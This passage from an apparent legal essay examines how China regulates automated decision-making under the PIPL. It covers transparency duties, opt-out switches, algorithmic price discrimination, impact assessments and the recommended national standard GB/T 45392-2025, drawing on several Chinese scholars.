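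An also disputes that algorithms are unknowable. Many models in everyday use are simple enough to follow, such as linear regression, whose basic method Chinese pupils learn in secondary school. For opaque models, engineers can build and study a simpler model that imitates part of the original. An is convincing about the simple models but acknowledges that these methods only approximate what a deep neural network does. An approximation can mislead an assessor about the unusual cases that matter.

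From this An concludes that the law should treat different duties differently. Telling people that an algorithm is making the decision requires no difficult technology, so An would make that duty strict and back it with serious consequences. An would keep publishing source code voluntary, but a company that declines should explain why. Impact assessment falls between these two. An would give it the same strict procedure and flexible content as the right to an explanation, backed by penalties, which Article 66 already provides. The flexible content fits Zhang's point, which An adopts, that each model needs its own measures.

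### Off switches and prices in practice

An traces how Chinese regulators wavered over a few months of 2021 on how firmly to require transparency. Guidance from September stated that algorithms "should" be transparent, and a draft of the rules on recommendation algorithms took the same position, but the final rules of December merely "encourage" it. When An logged in to the government's online register of algorithms, the form required the company's identity and basic facts about the algorithm, while details of the model and its training data were optional. Article 24(1) is still mandatory and, as a statute, outranks the December rules, but the authorities that enforce it are evidently reluctant to press companies for technical detail.

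The rule on personalised marketing is easier to check, since anyone can test whether an app has a working switch to turn personalisation off. It also had a precedent in the E-Commerce Law of 2018, which required online sellers that tailor search results to a consumer to show untailored results as well. A Chinese essay translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes that law and the consumer protection law as early responses to problems such as opaque and discriminatory algorithms.

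A working opt-out switch helps only the people who use it. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) ran a large survey of Chinese users for *算法悖论与制度因应* and found that people worry a great deal about algorithms but often act in ways that don't fit their worries, weighing their concern against the convenience of recommendations. Xu and Cheng want policy to move from transparency towards "algorithm literacy", so that users understand what they are choosing. Their survey suggests that a low number of complaints or opt-outs is poor evidence that people are content. It doesn't show that the switches fail, because a person can dislike profiling and still reasonably prefer a feed that suits them.

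The record looks worse for price discrimination. Wen and Zhu find that consumers very rarely win these cases, which is awkward for Shen because such lawsuits are the kind of after-the-fact accountability Shen prefers. A customer sees only one price, but to win they have to show that someone in the same position paid less and that the platform had no good reason for the difference. The platform holds nearly all the data. An assessment of the coupon program would contain much of what the customer needs, but nothing in Articles 55 and 56 entitles them to see it. A regulator is better placed to act because it can copy the assessment file.

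The vague standard of fairness adds to the difficulty. Zhang Xin (2024) returned to the subject three years after the PIPL passed in *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现*, which classifies algorithmic fairness by whom it concerns (individuals or groups) and by stage (starting point, process or outcome). Judging China's rules against this scheme, Zhang finds them unsystematic, hard to apply and unbalanced, with missing tools and blind spots in how they deal with both general-purpose and specific AI.

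The abstract criticises Chinese rules as a whole, not Article 24 in particular, but several of its complaints fit that article. The ban on unreasonable price differences protects individuals and concerns outcomes. Suppose the coupon program treats each customer consistently but gives fewer coupons to people with older phones, who are mostly poorer. Article 24(1) offers no way to decide whether this group has a grievance. Zhang would make non-discrimination the minimum standard and support it with lists of protected characteristics that vary by context and change over time, a consistent method for reviewing alleged discrimination, and impact assessment that examines both legality and necessity. Article 56 already covers both, but only for how a handler processes personal information. Zhang was still calling for impact assessment in 2024, which suggests some dissatisfaction with the assessments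 China already had.

### The national standard

A 2023 draft national standard on automated decision-making became final in 2025 and supplied some of the missing detail. The standard, *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), sets security requirements for automated decisions that use personal information. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued it in April. It took effect on 1 October as one of the six standards described in Digital Policy Alert's *6 cybersecurity national standards covering operational security and automated decision-making*.

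According to MLex, it has general requirements, separate ones for algorithms, for feature generation and for decision-making, and special ones for typical settings such as education. Feature generation means turning raw data into the inputs a model uses. Regulating this step is sensible because unfair pricing can begin there. If the delivery company turns its order records into a feature for "rarely compares prices", the program can use it to overcharge those customers, and an assessor who looks only at the final prices may not find out why.

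The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not compulsory. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) describes a related standard, which has the same prefix, as nonmandatory. Regulators cannot punish a handler merely for departing from the standard, but they and the courts can still use it as a guide to what transparency and fairness mean in Article 24(1). A company that ignores the standard may also find it harder to prove that it was not at fault. An's suggestion for voluntary rules, that handlers may depart from them but must explain why, would suit this standard well.
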